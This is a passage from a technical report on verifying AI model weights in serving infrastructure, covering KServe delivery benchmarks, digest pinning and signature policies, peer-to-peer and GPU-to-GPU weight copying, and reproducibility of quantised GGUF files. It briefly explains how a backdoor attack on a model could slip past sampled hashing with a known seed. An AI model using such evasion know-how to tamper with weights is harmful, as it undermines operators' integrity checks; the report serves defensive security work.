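The tests used packages of 2, 14 and 140 GB, the sizes of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion 16-bit weights. The tests ran on one rented Amazon machine with 8 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The image registry and the object store ran on the same machine, so differences in internet speed did not affect the results. Kliukovkin timed each start from the request to the first prediction and reported the median of ten runs, or five for the largest package.

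| Path | First start, 2 GB | First start, 14 GB | First start, 140 GB | Later start, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | 38.6 s | 7.4 min | 76.4 min | 11.7 s |
| Modelcar | 59.6 s | 6.1 min | 76.7 min | 15.8 s |
| Object storage | 39.6 s | 2.3 min | 38.6 min | 40.7 min |

Later starts from an image volume took between 11.4 and 11.7 seconds at all three sizes, because the node had already cached the weights. Object storage, which had no such cache, was 208 times slower at 140 GB.

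Caching makes the first start slower. At 140 GB, the image paths took about twice as long as a plain download, because the container runtime writes the image to disk and then unpacks it into a second location, while the initializer writes the files only once. The gap was wider at 14 GB, but at that size the object store could serve the files from memory, which gave the plain download an advantage.

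An image volume is slower than object storage the first time a node starts a model, but faster in total by the second start. Two starts took about 77 minutes with an image volume and 79 minutes with object storage, and every later start saves another 40 minutes. Red Hat's *Storing models* recommends images partly because they shorten startup by avoiding repeated downloads. The measurements support this for nodes that restart the same model, but not for nodes that serve a model once and then switch to another.

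The object-storage path also needs 140 GB of free disk for each copy of the server on a node, which the next pod cannot reuse. At 140 GB, the initializer also exceeded its memory limit, and the system kept killing it until Kliukovkin quadrupled the limit. The restarts may explain why the times for this path varied more than those for the others.

The 208-fold difference comes from comparing a cache with no cache. KServe has an optional feature that downloads models from object storage to chosen nodes in advance, but Kliukovkin left it out of the tests. A provider that already uses this feature would gain much less speed from switching to images, so its remaining reason to switch would be the admission check.

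Reading 140 GB from the test machine's disk takes about 18 minutes, so a later start that took 11.7 seconds can't have included rehashing the cached weights. The admission check and the runtime together verify that the node fetched the right image, but the operator has to trust the cached copy from then on.

### Hashing during the download or after it

If the check has to run in the storage initializer, it lengthens every start. The initializer can hash each block as it arrives, or it can read all the files back from disk and hash them after the download finishes. Kliukovkin timed both in a separate benchmark.

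At 140 GB, a plain download took 2,220.4 seconds and a download with hashing along the way took 2,219.8 seconds. The hashing added too little time to measure, and Kliukovkin gives the increase as under 0.1%. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards brought the total to 3,406.8 seconds, 53.4% more than the plain download. At 14 GB the separate pass added only 7.0%, because the files were still in memory when the hashing began.

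These percentages depend heavily on the test machine. The fraction of extra time a separate pass adds is the download speed divided by the speed of reading the files back and hashing them. At 140 GB, the download ran at about 63 MB per second and the second pass at about 118 MB per second, which gives 53%. The second pass ran close to the disk's maximum speed, so the processor must have spent most of that time waiting for data. At 14 GB, hashing didn't have to wait for the disk and ran at about 1 GB per second. If the disk had been that fast at 140 GB, the separate pass would have added roughly 6% to the download time, and if the download had been that fast too, the pass would have doubled the total time.

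Hashing during the download adds no time only while the processor can keep up with the incoming data. A 2 GB download from memory took 1.4 seconds without hashing and 2.3 seconds with it. Kliukovkin draws no conclusion from such short times, which varied by more than the time hashing added, but faster links between servers do make it harder for the processor to keep up.

Hashing during the download covers slightly less than a separate pass. It checks the bytes that arrived from the network, but the model server will load the bytes stored on disk. If the disk corrupts a block while writing it, this check still passes, whereas a separate pass that actually reads from the disk would catch the error. Kliukovkin's recommendation to hash during the download is still right for most providers, because catching a rare fault doesn't justify an extra 20 minutes per start. A provider with unreliable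 disks might decide otherwise.

### Pinning a digest or trusting a signer

Kliukovkin's design document, RFC 5789, proposes adding these checks to KServe. The design assumes that an attacker may control the storage or the network but can't edit the KServe configuration. It offers two kinds of check.

The first is digest pinning. The operator writes the expected digest into the model's configuration, and the initializer rejects any download that doesn't match. Because a model is a directory of files, the operator pins the digest of the manifest, which covers every file. This catches the same corruption and tampering as a signed manifest, but needs no signing keys on the cluster and no connection to a signing service.

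The second is a signature policy, in which the operator names an approved signer and the initializer accepts a model only if it has a valid OMS-format signature from that signer. This lets the operator move to a new release without copying a new digest into the configuration. But anything the signer has ever signed will pass, including a completely different model, so the design also compares the model's name, and its version if it has one, with what the operator expects. Older releases with valid signatures remain an open problem.

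Pinning seems the better default for a provider that serves its own models, because the provider knows exactly which release it has approved. It could verify the signature once, when it prepares the deployment, and then pin the digest of the verified manifest for every server. A signature policy is more useful to a company that takes frequent updates from an outside developer. The Coalition for Secure AI wants model consumers to decide which trust policies to enforce, arguing that they can then react more quickly when an attacker compromises a supplier.

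Pinning works badly with a model hub reference such as "main", which is meant to change. After a legitimate update, existing servers would keep running but new ones would refuse to start, because the files would no longer match the pin. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) uses such references in its sample configurations, which identify Llama models by their Hugging Face names, with no revision or digest. The same release pinned the outside tools in KServe's build process to exact hashes to guard against supply-chain attacks.

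KServe can already decrypt a model in the storage initializer, so the design also leaves open whether the provider should sign the encrypted files or the original ones. Signing the encrypted files lets the initializer reject a bad download before decrypting it, but the provider needs a new signature whenever it encrypts the model with a different key. If the provider signs the original files, one signature works for every encrypted copy, but the initializer has to decrypt data it hasn't yet verified.

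### What happens when a check fails

The design has two modes. In enforce mode, the initializer exits with an error when a check fails, so the model server never starts. In warn mode, the server starts anyway, and KServe records the failure in the service's status, an event and a metric.

Warn mode lets a provider that already runs hundreds of unsigned models find out which ones would fail, fix them, and then switch to enforce mode. Kliukovkin intends it to be temporary and says it doesn't guarantee integrity, since the server will load a tampered model before anyone reads the warning. The setting can differ between namespaces (divisions of a cluster, often one per team), so a provider can tighten the rules one team at a time. Only people with permissions over the whole cluster can change it, which prevents a team in a hurry from turning off its own protection.

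Enforce mode must also fail closed, which means blocking the server when the check can't run, for example because the signature is missing or the verifier has crashed. If the initializer let unsigned models through, an attacker who had replaced the weights in a bucket could defeat the check by deleting the signature file.

Software can also fail open by accident, as version 1.0 of the Sigstore tool did. While working on KServe, Kliukovkin fixed two timing bugs that could have let the project's automated tests run against a control system that had only half started.

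The drawback of failing closed is that an attacker with access to the storage can stop new servers from starting by deleting a signature or changing a single byte. Servers already running aren't affected, so the provider would notice only when it needed new ones to handle a busy period or replace a broken machine. Kliukovkin accepts this denial of service as the correct trade-off.

This trade-off is easy to accept because an attacker who can delete the signature can usually delete the weights too, and no server can start without weights, even if it skips the check. Enforce mode adds more risk when the check depends on something other than the storage. If the initializer has to contact an outside signing service, an outage there would stop the whole fleet from adding servers. Pinned digests and signing keys saved on the cluster avoid this dependence.

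### Checking with a separate operator

Providers can already use Sigstore's model-validation operator to check OMS signatures on Kubernetes, without waiting for KServe to adopt the design. An operator is a program that automates a task on a cluster. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an early version, which its developers still considered alpha software.

The cluster's administrator first creates a record with the paths of the model and its signature, and the identity of the expected signer. Anyone who deploys a server then adds a particular label to its pod. At admission, the operator adds an init container to any pod with this label. The container runs the Sigstore verification tool on the model files, and if verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

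The operator installs the check at admission, but the check runs later on the node, once the files are in place. It can therefore verify the files' actual bytes, which a check that runs only at admission can't. It also works with any serving software that reads a model from a mounted volume.

Kliukovkin's main criticism is that the operator has no information about how the model got onto the volume. Because another program downloads the files, the operator can't hash them as they arrive. It has to read the whole model back afterwards, which is the slow method in the benchmark. On the test machine's disk, that would take about 20 minutes for a 140 GB model at each start. If KServe's initializer downloads the model in the same pod, the check must also come after the download, since Kubernetes runs init containers in order. The operator has no digest pinning and can't report a failure through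 KServe's status messages.

Requiring the label is a more serious weakness. The operator ignores any pod without it, so someone who forgets the label gets an unchecked server and no error message. Adding the label later has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. An administrator could prevent this with an admission policy that rejects any model-serving pod without the label. The early version also allowed only one validation record per namespace, which is awkward for a team that serves several models.

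The operator's init container, like the check proposed for KServe, runs once per pod and does not run again when only the model server restarts. The operator also has a prototype mode in which an extra container keeps checking the files while the server runs. This would detect a later change, but each check rereads the whole model from a disk that the server may also need.

Sigstore's developers plan for the operator to support models packaged as images and to verify their signed manifests at admission, without downloading the weights. Mikhalev has already done something similar with Kyverno.

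### What KServe has adopted

By the time of Kliukovkin's study in July 2026, KServe had merged the image-volume path into its main code. The oci+fetch path and the verification design were still under review, and Kliukovkin warned that the verification design might change. The last release before the study, version 0.18 in April, extended KServe's model caches so that a team could keep one for its own namespace. Spolti's announcement covers security changes in some detail but lists no signature or digest check for models.

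An operator should therefore assume that KServe doesn't verify downloads from object storage unless the documentation for the installed version says it does. The measurements need repeating before anyone plans a large fleet around them. Kliukovkin wrote both the new delivery paths and the proposal, and has published the test software and raw data so that others can check the results. Nobody has measured what happens when a hundred nodes request the same 140 GB image at once, or how much time the signature check itself adds.

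For a new deployment on a recent version of Kubernetes, image volumes with a Kyverno policy are the simplest choice, because the container runtime already enforces the digest. A provider that has to keep its models in object storage can use the Sigstore operator or write its own check. KServe lets an administrator replace the standard storage initializer with a custom one, which could hash the files as they arrive and fail if they don't match the manifest.

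## How are shards checked when servers copy weights from one another?

A fleet that fetches every copy of its weights from central storage moves the same bytes many times. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes a system for avoiding this repetition, and reports that DeepSeek-V4 Pro takes up 806 GiB, so ten servers starting together pull about 8 TiB over one connection. Once one server has the weights, the others can copy them over the cluster's internal network, which is usually much faster. Farias and Sammons (2026) report in *60x Faster Cold Starts* that a worker at the video-generation company Runway downloads from cloud storage at 2–10 gigabits per second, while the links between GPU machines carry 200–400. Runway deploys dozens of times a day, often with no change to the weights, and copying between GPUs saves it 347 TB of transfers daily.

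One sender can't supply a large fleet with weights. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) identifies broadcasting from a single source as the bottleneck in reinforcement learning, where a trainer keeps sending new weights to the servers that run the model. Newer systems therefore use many senders. In ModelExpress, every server that finishes loading becomes a source for the next ones, so a single compromised server could spread altered weights through the fleet.

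### Copying files in chunks

Dragonfly is an open-source system for distributing files among servers. According to the project, when a server requests a file that no peer has yet, a scheduler has a "seed peer" download it from the source, and the file then spreads in pieces. The target in the client's source code is at most 500 pieces per file, each between 4 and 64 MiB. One of Llama's 4.5 GB weight files would be split into about 270 pieces of 16 MiB.

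Dragonfly's client code gets a piece and its digest from the same peer. Comparing the two can reveal damage in transit, but a malicious peer can alter the piece and send a matching digest. Dragonfly's hashing package also supports CRC32, according to pkg.go.dev's *digest* (2026). CRC32 is meant to catch accidental errors, and an attacker can easily construct different data with the same checksum. An operator should therefore check each finished file against the signed manifest, although a failed check doesn't show which peer sent the bad piece.

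Hugging Face's storage system, Xet, gives each chunk of a file an address computed from the chunk's contents. *XET* (Denis, 2026), a draft internet standard, limits chunks to 128 KiB. Chunk boundaries depend on the data itself, so inserting a few bytes into a file leaves most of the other chunks unchanged. According to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026), this lets different versions of a file share storage. Xet hashes every chunk with BLAKE3 and combines the digests in a Merkle tree with up to nine branches at each node. A final hash of the root identifies the file.

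Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol* describes these hashes as keys for removing duplicates and verifying integrity. They protect a receiver only if it recomputes them. Denis's rules for rebuilding a file include a check of the total size, but a chunk can be altered without changing its size. The file's hash must also come from a trusted source. The provider could add it to the signed manifest, where it would need its own entry because it differs from the file's SHA-256 digest.

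With a trusted root, a server can accept chunks from peers it doesn't trust. Suppose the provider has cut the 140 GB model into 35,000 chunks of 4 MB and signed the root of their Merkle tree. A new server does the following:

1. It verifies the signature and keeps the root.
2. It asks any peer for the full list of chunk digests, which is about 1.1 MB.
3. It rebuilds the tree from the list. If the result differs from the signed root, it discards the list and asks another peer.
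4. It downloads chunks from several peers at once and hashes each one as it arrives.
5. If a digest doesn't match the list, it discards that chunk, fetches it from elsewhere and stops using the peer that sent it.

A malicious peer can still waste the server's time, but it can't get an altered chunk accepted. With smaller chunks, the server has less data to download again after a failed check, but the list is longer. Xet's chunks average roughly 64 KiB, so the list for this model would be about 68 MB.

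### Copying from another GPU

A server that copies weight files must still load, split and perhaps quantise the weights. A server that copies the weights from another GPU can skip most of this work, because the sender has already done it. NVIDIA reports that ModelExpress moves the weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro, along with compiled GPU routines, in under 10 seconds and reduces startup time from 8 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds.

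Runway's system, NCCLBack, uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The new worker builds the model with empty tensors, and the loaded worker sends the values one tensor at a time, in alphabetical order by name. If the two sides used different orders, the values could land in the wrong tensors without causing an error. NCCL has no integrity check, so Farias and Sammons had to add one.

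ModelExpress uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Before copying, it computes an identifier from the model and the settings that determine tensor layout, and it considers only peers with the same identifier. If a copy fails partway, it resets the model before trying another method. These steps prevent a server from using incompatible or half-written weights. But NVIDIA describes no digest check on the tensors, so operators should assume that a server would accept altered weights from a compatible peer.

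Another approach is to test how the copied model behaves. NVIDIA's *Checkpoint-Engine Refit* describes a transfer that also converted a small Qwen model from 16-bit to FP8. The verifier found that the two versions' log-probabilities differed by 0.095 on average and by 0.18 at most. NVIDIA points out that the differences include rounding error, so the test doesn't show that the transfer was exact. A comparison like this should catch scrambled tensors, but it would probably miss a backdoor like BadEngram's.

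### Digests for each GPU's slice

The digests in the release manifest can't check a GPU-to-GPU copy, because the sending GPU no longer holds the files. Take a tiny matrix with four rows and four columns, in which each number's first digit gives its row and the second its column:

```
11  12  13  14
21  22  23  24
31  32  33  34
41  42  43  44
```

The file stores the numbers row by row. If four GPUs split the matrix by rows, GPU 0 holds 11, 12, 13 and 14, which form one continuous part of the file. If they split it by columns, GPU 0 holds 11, 21, 31 and 41, which are scattered through the file. Either way, a GPU cannot compute the file's digest from its own slice.

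The provider can solve this by loading the approved files on a trusted machine, splitting them exactly as the servers do, and signing a digest for each slice. For the column split, the signed list might look like this, with invented digests:

```
tensor    layer 0, attention output, 4 x 4, 16-bit
split     by columns across 4 GPUs
GPU 0     11  21  31  41      3fa1
GPU 1     12  22  32  42      c07e
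GPU 2     13  23  33  43      58d2
GPU 3     14  24  34  44      e94b
```

(The real list would contain the digests but not the weights.) When GPU 2 on a new server receives its slice from a peer, it hashes the four numbers and checks that the result is 58d2. The check fails if the peer has changed the 33 to a 35 or sent GPU 1's slice by mistake.

A digest of the whole matrix would be simpler to publish and would work for any number of GPUs, but the server would first have to reassemble the four slices in their original order. Slice digests avoid this step but apply to only one layout. The hash should also cover the tensor's name, shape, number type and position in the split. Otherwise, a receiver could misread correct bytes, for example by treating a column of four numbers as a two-by-two block.

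Llama 3.3 70B has about 720 tensors, so the lists for a four-GPU layout hold fewer than 3,000 digests and take up less than 100 kB. Loading one copy on a trusted machine adds little work for a fleet with hundreds of servers.

Runway had failures in production when the layout of a model's weights changed. NCCLBack originally hashed the weights right after download, but some models then converted them to FP8. The receivers hashed the FP8 weights, compared the result with the 16-bit hashes and crashed. Runway now hashes each model once it is ready to serve. In another incident, engineers changed how a model was split, but its identifier stayed the same, so workers with different layouts tried to copy from one another and hung.

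Some systems already prepare the exact bytes each GPU needs, which would make slice digests easier to add. *FlashBoot* (2026) splits, quantises and rearranges the weights once, in advance, then moves each GPU's share as one continuous range of bytes, which a single digest could cover. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a reinforcement-learning system, the sender builds a copy of the receiving engine's model in ordinary memory and runs the engine's own loading code on it. The sender could also compute digests from this copy. For one model, Kimi K2, however, the receiver quantises the weights again after each transfer, so a digest of the transferred weights would not match the weights the GPU uses.

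A check on transferred bytes can also miss part of a model. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes training Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model used in the BadEngram attack. The training system sends about 260 GB of weights to the serving engines after every step but never sends the 95 GiB lookup table, because each engine keeps its own copy. The engines would have to verify the table separately.

### Hashing only a sample

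Farias and Sammons considered hashing every byte too slow, so NCCLBack picks 100 random elements from each tensor, converts them to 16-bit numbers, hashes them and combines the results into one hash per layer. This takes seconds rather than minutes. They write that the check catches any corruption affecting "more than a vanishingly small fraction of the weights."

Checking 100 random elements of a tensor is unreliable when few of its weights have changed. If a fraction f has changed, the chance that the sample misses every change is (1 − f)^100, which is 37% when 1% of the weights have changed and 0.6% when 5% have. Corruption in many tensors is easier to catch because the check samples each one. But Farias and Sammons introduce the problem with the example of a single flipped bit, and in a matrix of 67 million weights the sample would include the affected weight about once in 670,000 tries.

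Sampling gives even less protection against an attacker. NCCLBack uses a fixed seed so that both sides choose the same elements. Anyone who knows the seed can leave those elements alone and change all the others. The BadEngram attack altered only six tensors, so it would have needed to leave at most 600 of their millions of weights unchanged.

The reference hashes come from the first worker to load the model from storage, so if that worker loads the wrong weights, every later copy will match them. The model's identifier depends on a CRC32C checksum of the stored file, but an attacker can deliberately create a different file with the same checksum. NCCLBack is a reasonable way to catch the loading bugs that Runway had, but it would need full hashes and a signed list to detect tampering.

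### Authenticating the peers

Before a transfer, NCCLBack's two workers exchange random numbers through Redis, a shared database. Each adds one to the other's number and writes it back. Farias and Sammons intend this only to confirm that both workers are running and ready. It doesn't verify the workers' identities, because anyone who can write to the database could send the same reply. Anyone with that access could also replace the reference hashes, which are stored there too.

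ModelExpress uses a central server to help workers find sources to copy weights from. The example configuration in NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* documentation connects to this server over plain HTTP. Unless the cluster protects the connection in some other way, an attacker on the network could impersonate the server and direct workers to a malicious source. Mutual TLS, in which both sides of a connection prove their identity with certificates, would prevent this.

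Servers need to check digests even when they authenticate one another, because a compromised server still has a valid certificate. A provider with private weights also needs to control which machines can copy them, because digests don't keep weights secret.

RDMA makes permissions especially important. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes training GPUs that write new weights directly into the memory of serving GPUs, and can update a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. The serving machines get no indication that a transfer is happening. A receiver would therefore need a signal that the transfer had finished before it could hash the weights. It would also have to revoke the sender's write permission, or the sender could change the weights after the check. In ModelExpress, the new server reads from its peer instead, so no other machine needs permission to write to its memory. This seems safer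 for serving a fixed release.

### Formats that can run code

A receiver should verify data before loading it, because loading some formats can run code. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can make Python call a function during loading, so a malicious file can give an attacker control of the machine before anyone inspects the weights.

According to CVE-2025-32444, the inference engine vLLM had this problem on its internal connections when used with Mooncake, a system for moving data between servers. Versions from 0.6.5 up to, but not including, 0.8.5 read pickled messages from unauthenticated connections that accepted traffic on every network interface, so an attacker who could reach one could run code on the server. Restricting what pickle can load helps, but the restrictions can fail. According to CVE-2025-32434, a malicious file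 could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even when the user had selected the "weights only" loading mode.

Safetensors files and raw GPU-to-GPU copies contain only numbers and simple descriptions, so they avoid this danger. The messages that arrange a transfer need an equally simple format, such as JSON.

ModelExpress also copies compiled GPU routines between servers so that each one doesn't have to compile them. These routines are programs, so a malicious peer could use them to run its own code on the receiving GPU without exploiting a flaw in the file format. NVIDIA says that ModelExpress verifies the files before installing them, but doesn't say what it compares them with. An operator who copies compiled routines to speed up startup should sign them along with the release.

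### When hashing is slower than copying

Hashing kept up with a slow disk in the KServe tests, but it can't keep up as easily with a fast network. SHA-256 ran at about 1 GB per second once the files were in memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that a CPU would take 50–100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB one after another, or 1.4–2.8 GB per second. Together, these figures suggest a range of 1–2.8 GB per second for one processor core, though neither is a careful single-core measurement. At that speed, one core would need 50–140 seconds to hash the 140 GB model.

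| Path | Speed | Time to move 140 GB | Cores needed to hash at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow disk in the KServe tests | 0.13 GB/s | 18 min | 1 |
| Cloud storage at Runway | 0.25–1.25 GB/s | 2–9 min | 1–2 |
| Fast local drive (assumed speed) | 7 GB/s | 20 s | 3–7 |
| Link between GPU machines at Runway | 25–50 GB/s | 3–6 s | 9–50 |
| Between machines in *FlashNext-RL* | 390 GB/s | 0.4 s | 140–390 |

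Hashing on one core can therefore keep up with cloud storage but not with a fast local drive. Adding cores helps only if the provider has signed many separate digests, because SHA-256 must process each input in order. Slice digests and Merkle trees both allow parallel hashing.

The last row overstates the problem. *FlashNext-RL* sends 260 GB to a machine in only 0.7 seconds, but the complete update takes 15–18 seconds because the software also has to gather, convert and load the weights. A receiver that hashed each part while waiting for the next would need to process about 17 GB per second on average, which is possible with 6 to 17 cores. However, it would first have to copy the weights from the GPUs back to ordinary memory, which takes time and adds traffic.

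Hashing on the GPU avoids that copy. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cuts each tensor into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. On GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and took up 8.6 GB, an A100 GPU computed the SHA-256 tree up to 52 times as fast as a CPU hashed the model. The method needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory, and four types of GPU produced identical digests.

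If the CPU in this comparison hashed 1–2.8 GB per second, the A100 reached roughly 50–150 GB per second. Eight such GPUs, each hashing its own 17.5 GB of the 140 GB model, would finish in about a third of a second or less. This extrapolates from a model that is small by current standards, but it suggests that fleets wouldn't need sampling to save time. The main burden would be signing, because the provider would need to sign the roots of these trees as well as its ordinary file digests.

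Sentry also signs models on the GPU, which involves copying the private key into GPU memory. This risk seems unnecessary. The GPU is useful for hashing gigabytes of weights, but the data to sign can be as short as 558 bytes, which a protected hardware device could easily sign.

### Intel's proposal

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar design for Intel GPUs. Each GPU would hash its own part of the model, and the GPUs would then combine their hashes in one Merkle tree. When a new version changes only a few tensors, the software would rehash those and reuse the other digests. They list as a future capability that Intel hardware would protect the CPU and GPU together and issue a signed statement that the check had run correctly.

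The paper includes code for the hashing routines but no measured speeds, and its "Performance Results" section is empty, so its performance claims are projections. It projects that checking a 100 GB model would take seconds instead of minutes. Gan and Ghodsi's measurements on NVIDIA GPUs make this plausible, but the paper's own CPU estimate implies 36–72 seconds for such a model, not the "several minutes" it gives elsewhere.

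Another claim is that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That would require hashing more than 1,000 GB per second, several times the A100 speed estimated above. In support, Spoczynski and Melara note that the fastest GPUs can read up to 3,000 GB per second from memory. But this is only an upper limit on hashing speed, because the GPU also has to compute the SHA-256 hashes.

They also argue that hashing on the GPU closes the gap between checking the weights on the CPU and using them on the GPU. It could do so if the GPU hashed the same copy of the weights that it then used. However, the paper's example PyTorch code reads the file and hashes it on the GPU, then opens the file again to load the model, so an attacker could replace the file between the two reads. The code also marks the model as verified as soon as it has computed the hash, and checks that hash only if the caller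 supplies the signers' keys. Sentry avoids the second read by hashing the tensors already in GPU memory.

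## How can a quantised copy be tied to the approved weights?

All the checks so far compare two copies of the same bytes, so they can't link a quantised copy to the release it came from. The signature on the original weights doesn't cover the quantised copy, and a quantiser's signature shows who made the copy but not that they made it faithfully.

### Who does the quantising?

Some developers quantise their own models. IBM, for example, publishes automated workflows that convert its Granite models to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models. The workflows for Granite 4.2 use llama.cpp release b9850. IBM also publishes the original weights, so anyone else can make a quantised copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines one such copy of the 3-billion-parameter Granite 4.2 model. A Hugging Face publisher called bartowski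 made it with a later llama.cpp release, b10603.

A provider that quantises its own release controls every input to the conversion, so it can save them all, repeat the conversion on a second machine and compare the results. Its main worry is a compromised tool or a malicious insider. When a third party quantises the model, different organisations sign the source and the copy, and nothing cryptographic connects the two signatures. The third party usually also supplies its own calibration data, metadata and 16-bit conversion of the developer's checkpoint.

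The Coalition for Secure AI suggests "signature chaining" as the next step for organisations that already sign individual models. The signed record for each derived model refers to the signed record for its source, so an auditor can trace a quantised copy back to a named release. But each link is only the signer's claim that one model was derived from another, and checking that claim requires re-deriving the copy from its source.

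### What determines the bytes of a quantised copy

The earlier example of quantisation took its scale directly from the largest weight. The 4-bit formats in llama.cpp divide each tensor into blocks, give each block its own scale, and search for the scale that loses the least information. Suppose a tiny block holds the weights 0.70, 0.24, −0.33 and 0.10, and the codes are whole numbers from −8 to 7. The software might compare two scales:

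| | Scale 0.10 | Scale 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored codes | 7, 2, −3, 1 | 6, 2, −3, 1 |
| Restored weights | 0.70, 0.20, −0.30, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.22, −0.33, 0.11 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.0025 | 0.0021 |

The scale of 0.11 has the lower error, so the software stores that scale and the codes 6, 2, −3 and 1.

Calibration data can change this choice. To calibrate, the software runs the original model on sample text and records which weights matter most to its output. If an error in the first weight counts double, the total for 0.11 rises to 0.0037, while the total for 0.10 stays at 0.0025 because that scale stores the first weight exactly. The software now picks 0.10, and the first code becomes 7.

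Anyone who wants to make the same copy again therefore needs more than the original weights. The output depends on:

- **the source weights**, meaning the exact 16-bit file that went into the conversion;
- **the recipe**, which sets the format of each tensor, since a "4-bit" file usually keeps some tensors at higher precision;
- **the calibration data**, which llama.cpp stores in a file called an importance matrix, or imatrix;
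- **the software version**;
- **the build settings**, such as the compiler, its options and the type of processor.

A GGUF file also contains the tokenizer and chat template, so Liu and Tsai include these in the specification.

### How a compiler can change the weights

Build settings matter because of how processors round numbers. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates a × b + c in one step and rounds only at the end. Without it, the processor rounds twice, once after multiplying and again after adding.

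For example, a processor that keeps three significant digits might add 1.23 × 1.02 to a running total of 0.114. The exact product is 1.2546. With separate instructions, the processor rounds this to 1.25, adds 0.114 to get 1.364, and rounds to 1.36. With the fused instruction, it adds 0.114 to the exact product, gets 1.3686, and rounds to 1.37.

Suppose this number is the total error of a candidate scale, and the best scale so far has an error of 1.37. The software replaces the best scale only if the new error is lower, so it switches to the new scale with separate instructions but keeps the old one with the fused instruction. Real processors keep more digits, so the choice differs only when two scales are almost equally good. But a large model has hundreds of millions of blocks, and some will have such near-ties.

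Liu and Tsai quantised the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Arm-based Mac and an x86 Linux machine, using the same release of llama.cpp. Each machine gave identical results when it repeated a conversion, but three of the four formats differed between the machines. Only the Mac's compiler had fused the multiplications and additions. The one format that matched was Q8_0, an 8-bit format with no scale search.

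The differences were in the weights, and the metadata was identical. About one in 800 of the bytes that store scales and one in 3,000 of the bytes that store codes differed. The fraction of differing bytes grew with model size across the three sizes tested, up to 14 billion parameters.

Turning off "floating-point contraction" (the fusing of the two operations) with a single compiler option made all four formats match. This had no measurable effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

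The developer of ggufpacker, a tool that packages the inputs of a GGUF conversion so that other machines can repeat it, wrote this fix and proposed it to llama.cpp in July 2026 as pull request 25353. llama.cpp had not adopted it by September. According to Liu and Tsai, ggufpacker publishes records of bit-exact rebuilds, on different machines, of copies made with the fix. It can also rebuild older Q8_0 copies exactly, but older copies in most of the formats with a scale search need a correction file.

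Compiler defaults can also change between versions. *Resolve #883 "Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour"* describes the same problem in codec software from 3GPP, the mobile-phone standards body. Apple's compiler began fusing these operations by default in version 14, and the codec's output stopped being bit-exact. The developers fixed this with the same option.

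### 198 repositories and no complete record

Liu and Tsai studied how many quantised copies an outsider could re-derive, using the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each repository, they examined a representative file and looked for the source weights, the version of the quantising software, the calibration data and the build settings. No repository had all four.

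This result was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no standard field for the software release or the build settings. Liu and Tsai therefore searched the model cards too. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use standard templates. None named the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting used for the conversion.

The other inputs were easier to find. For 148 of the repositories, the source weights were public and any calibration data was available. This count treats the declared base model as the source, which may be wrong for a fine-tuned model. If the repository itself has to contain a full-precision file, the number falls to 111.

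So the zero reflects the file format at least as much as publishers' habits. A verifier can sometimes still re-derive a file by guessing the missing settings and checking whether the digests match, which worked for at least three of the 198. The census covers files that people mostly download to run on their own machines, so it provides no evidence about what large providers record when they quantise models for their own clusters.

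### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four of bartowski's Qwen repositories. These cases were favourable because each repository included the full-precision weights and the imatrix, and its model card listed the llama.cpp release. The table shows how many tensors matched as Liu and Tsai supplied the missing information.

| File | Tensors | Arm, model card only | Arm, recipe added | Arm, recipe added and contraction off | x86, recipe added |
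|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 184 | 252 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 298 | 334 | 334 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 141 | 141 | 141 | 170 |

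With the recipe and the right build setting, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86, and five on Arm. From the model card alone, only one did. (For the Qwen3.5 files, the x86 build leaves the operations separate by default, so it needs no special option. The Qwen2.5 files follow the standard recipe, so adding it changes nothing.)

The recipe mattered because the label on the model card, "Q4_K_M", doesn't fully describe the Qwen3.5 files. The publisher had kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others in 5-, 6- or 8-bit formats, and these choices differed from llama.cpp's standard ones for 75 to 100 tensors. Liu and Tsai read the publisher's choices from the header of the published file. They also tested all 23 formats that bartowski offered for the 0.8B model. All 23 matched with the recipe, and none matched with the label alone. For the 4-bit Granite copy, using the recipe raised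 the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363.

Reading the recipe from the file under test is reasonable for an experiment, but a provider should approve the recipe in advance. Otherwise, a malicious quantiser could choose very low precision for the layers that matter most, and the rebuilt file would still match the one under test.

The two partial failures on Arm were harmless. Each involved one tensor with all-zero blocks, which the two types of processor store as different codes for the same numbers. A bit-for-bit comparison still fails, so the record has to include the processor type unless llama.cpp changes how it handles such blocks.

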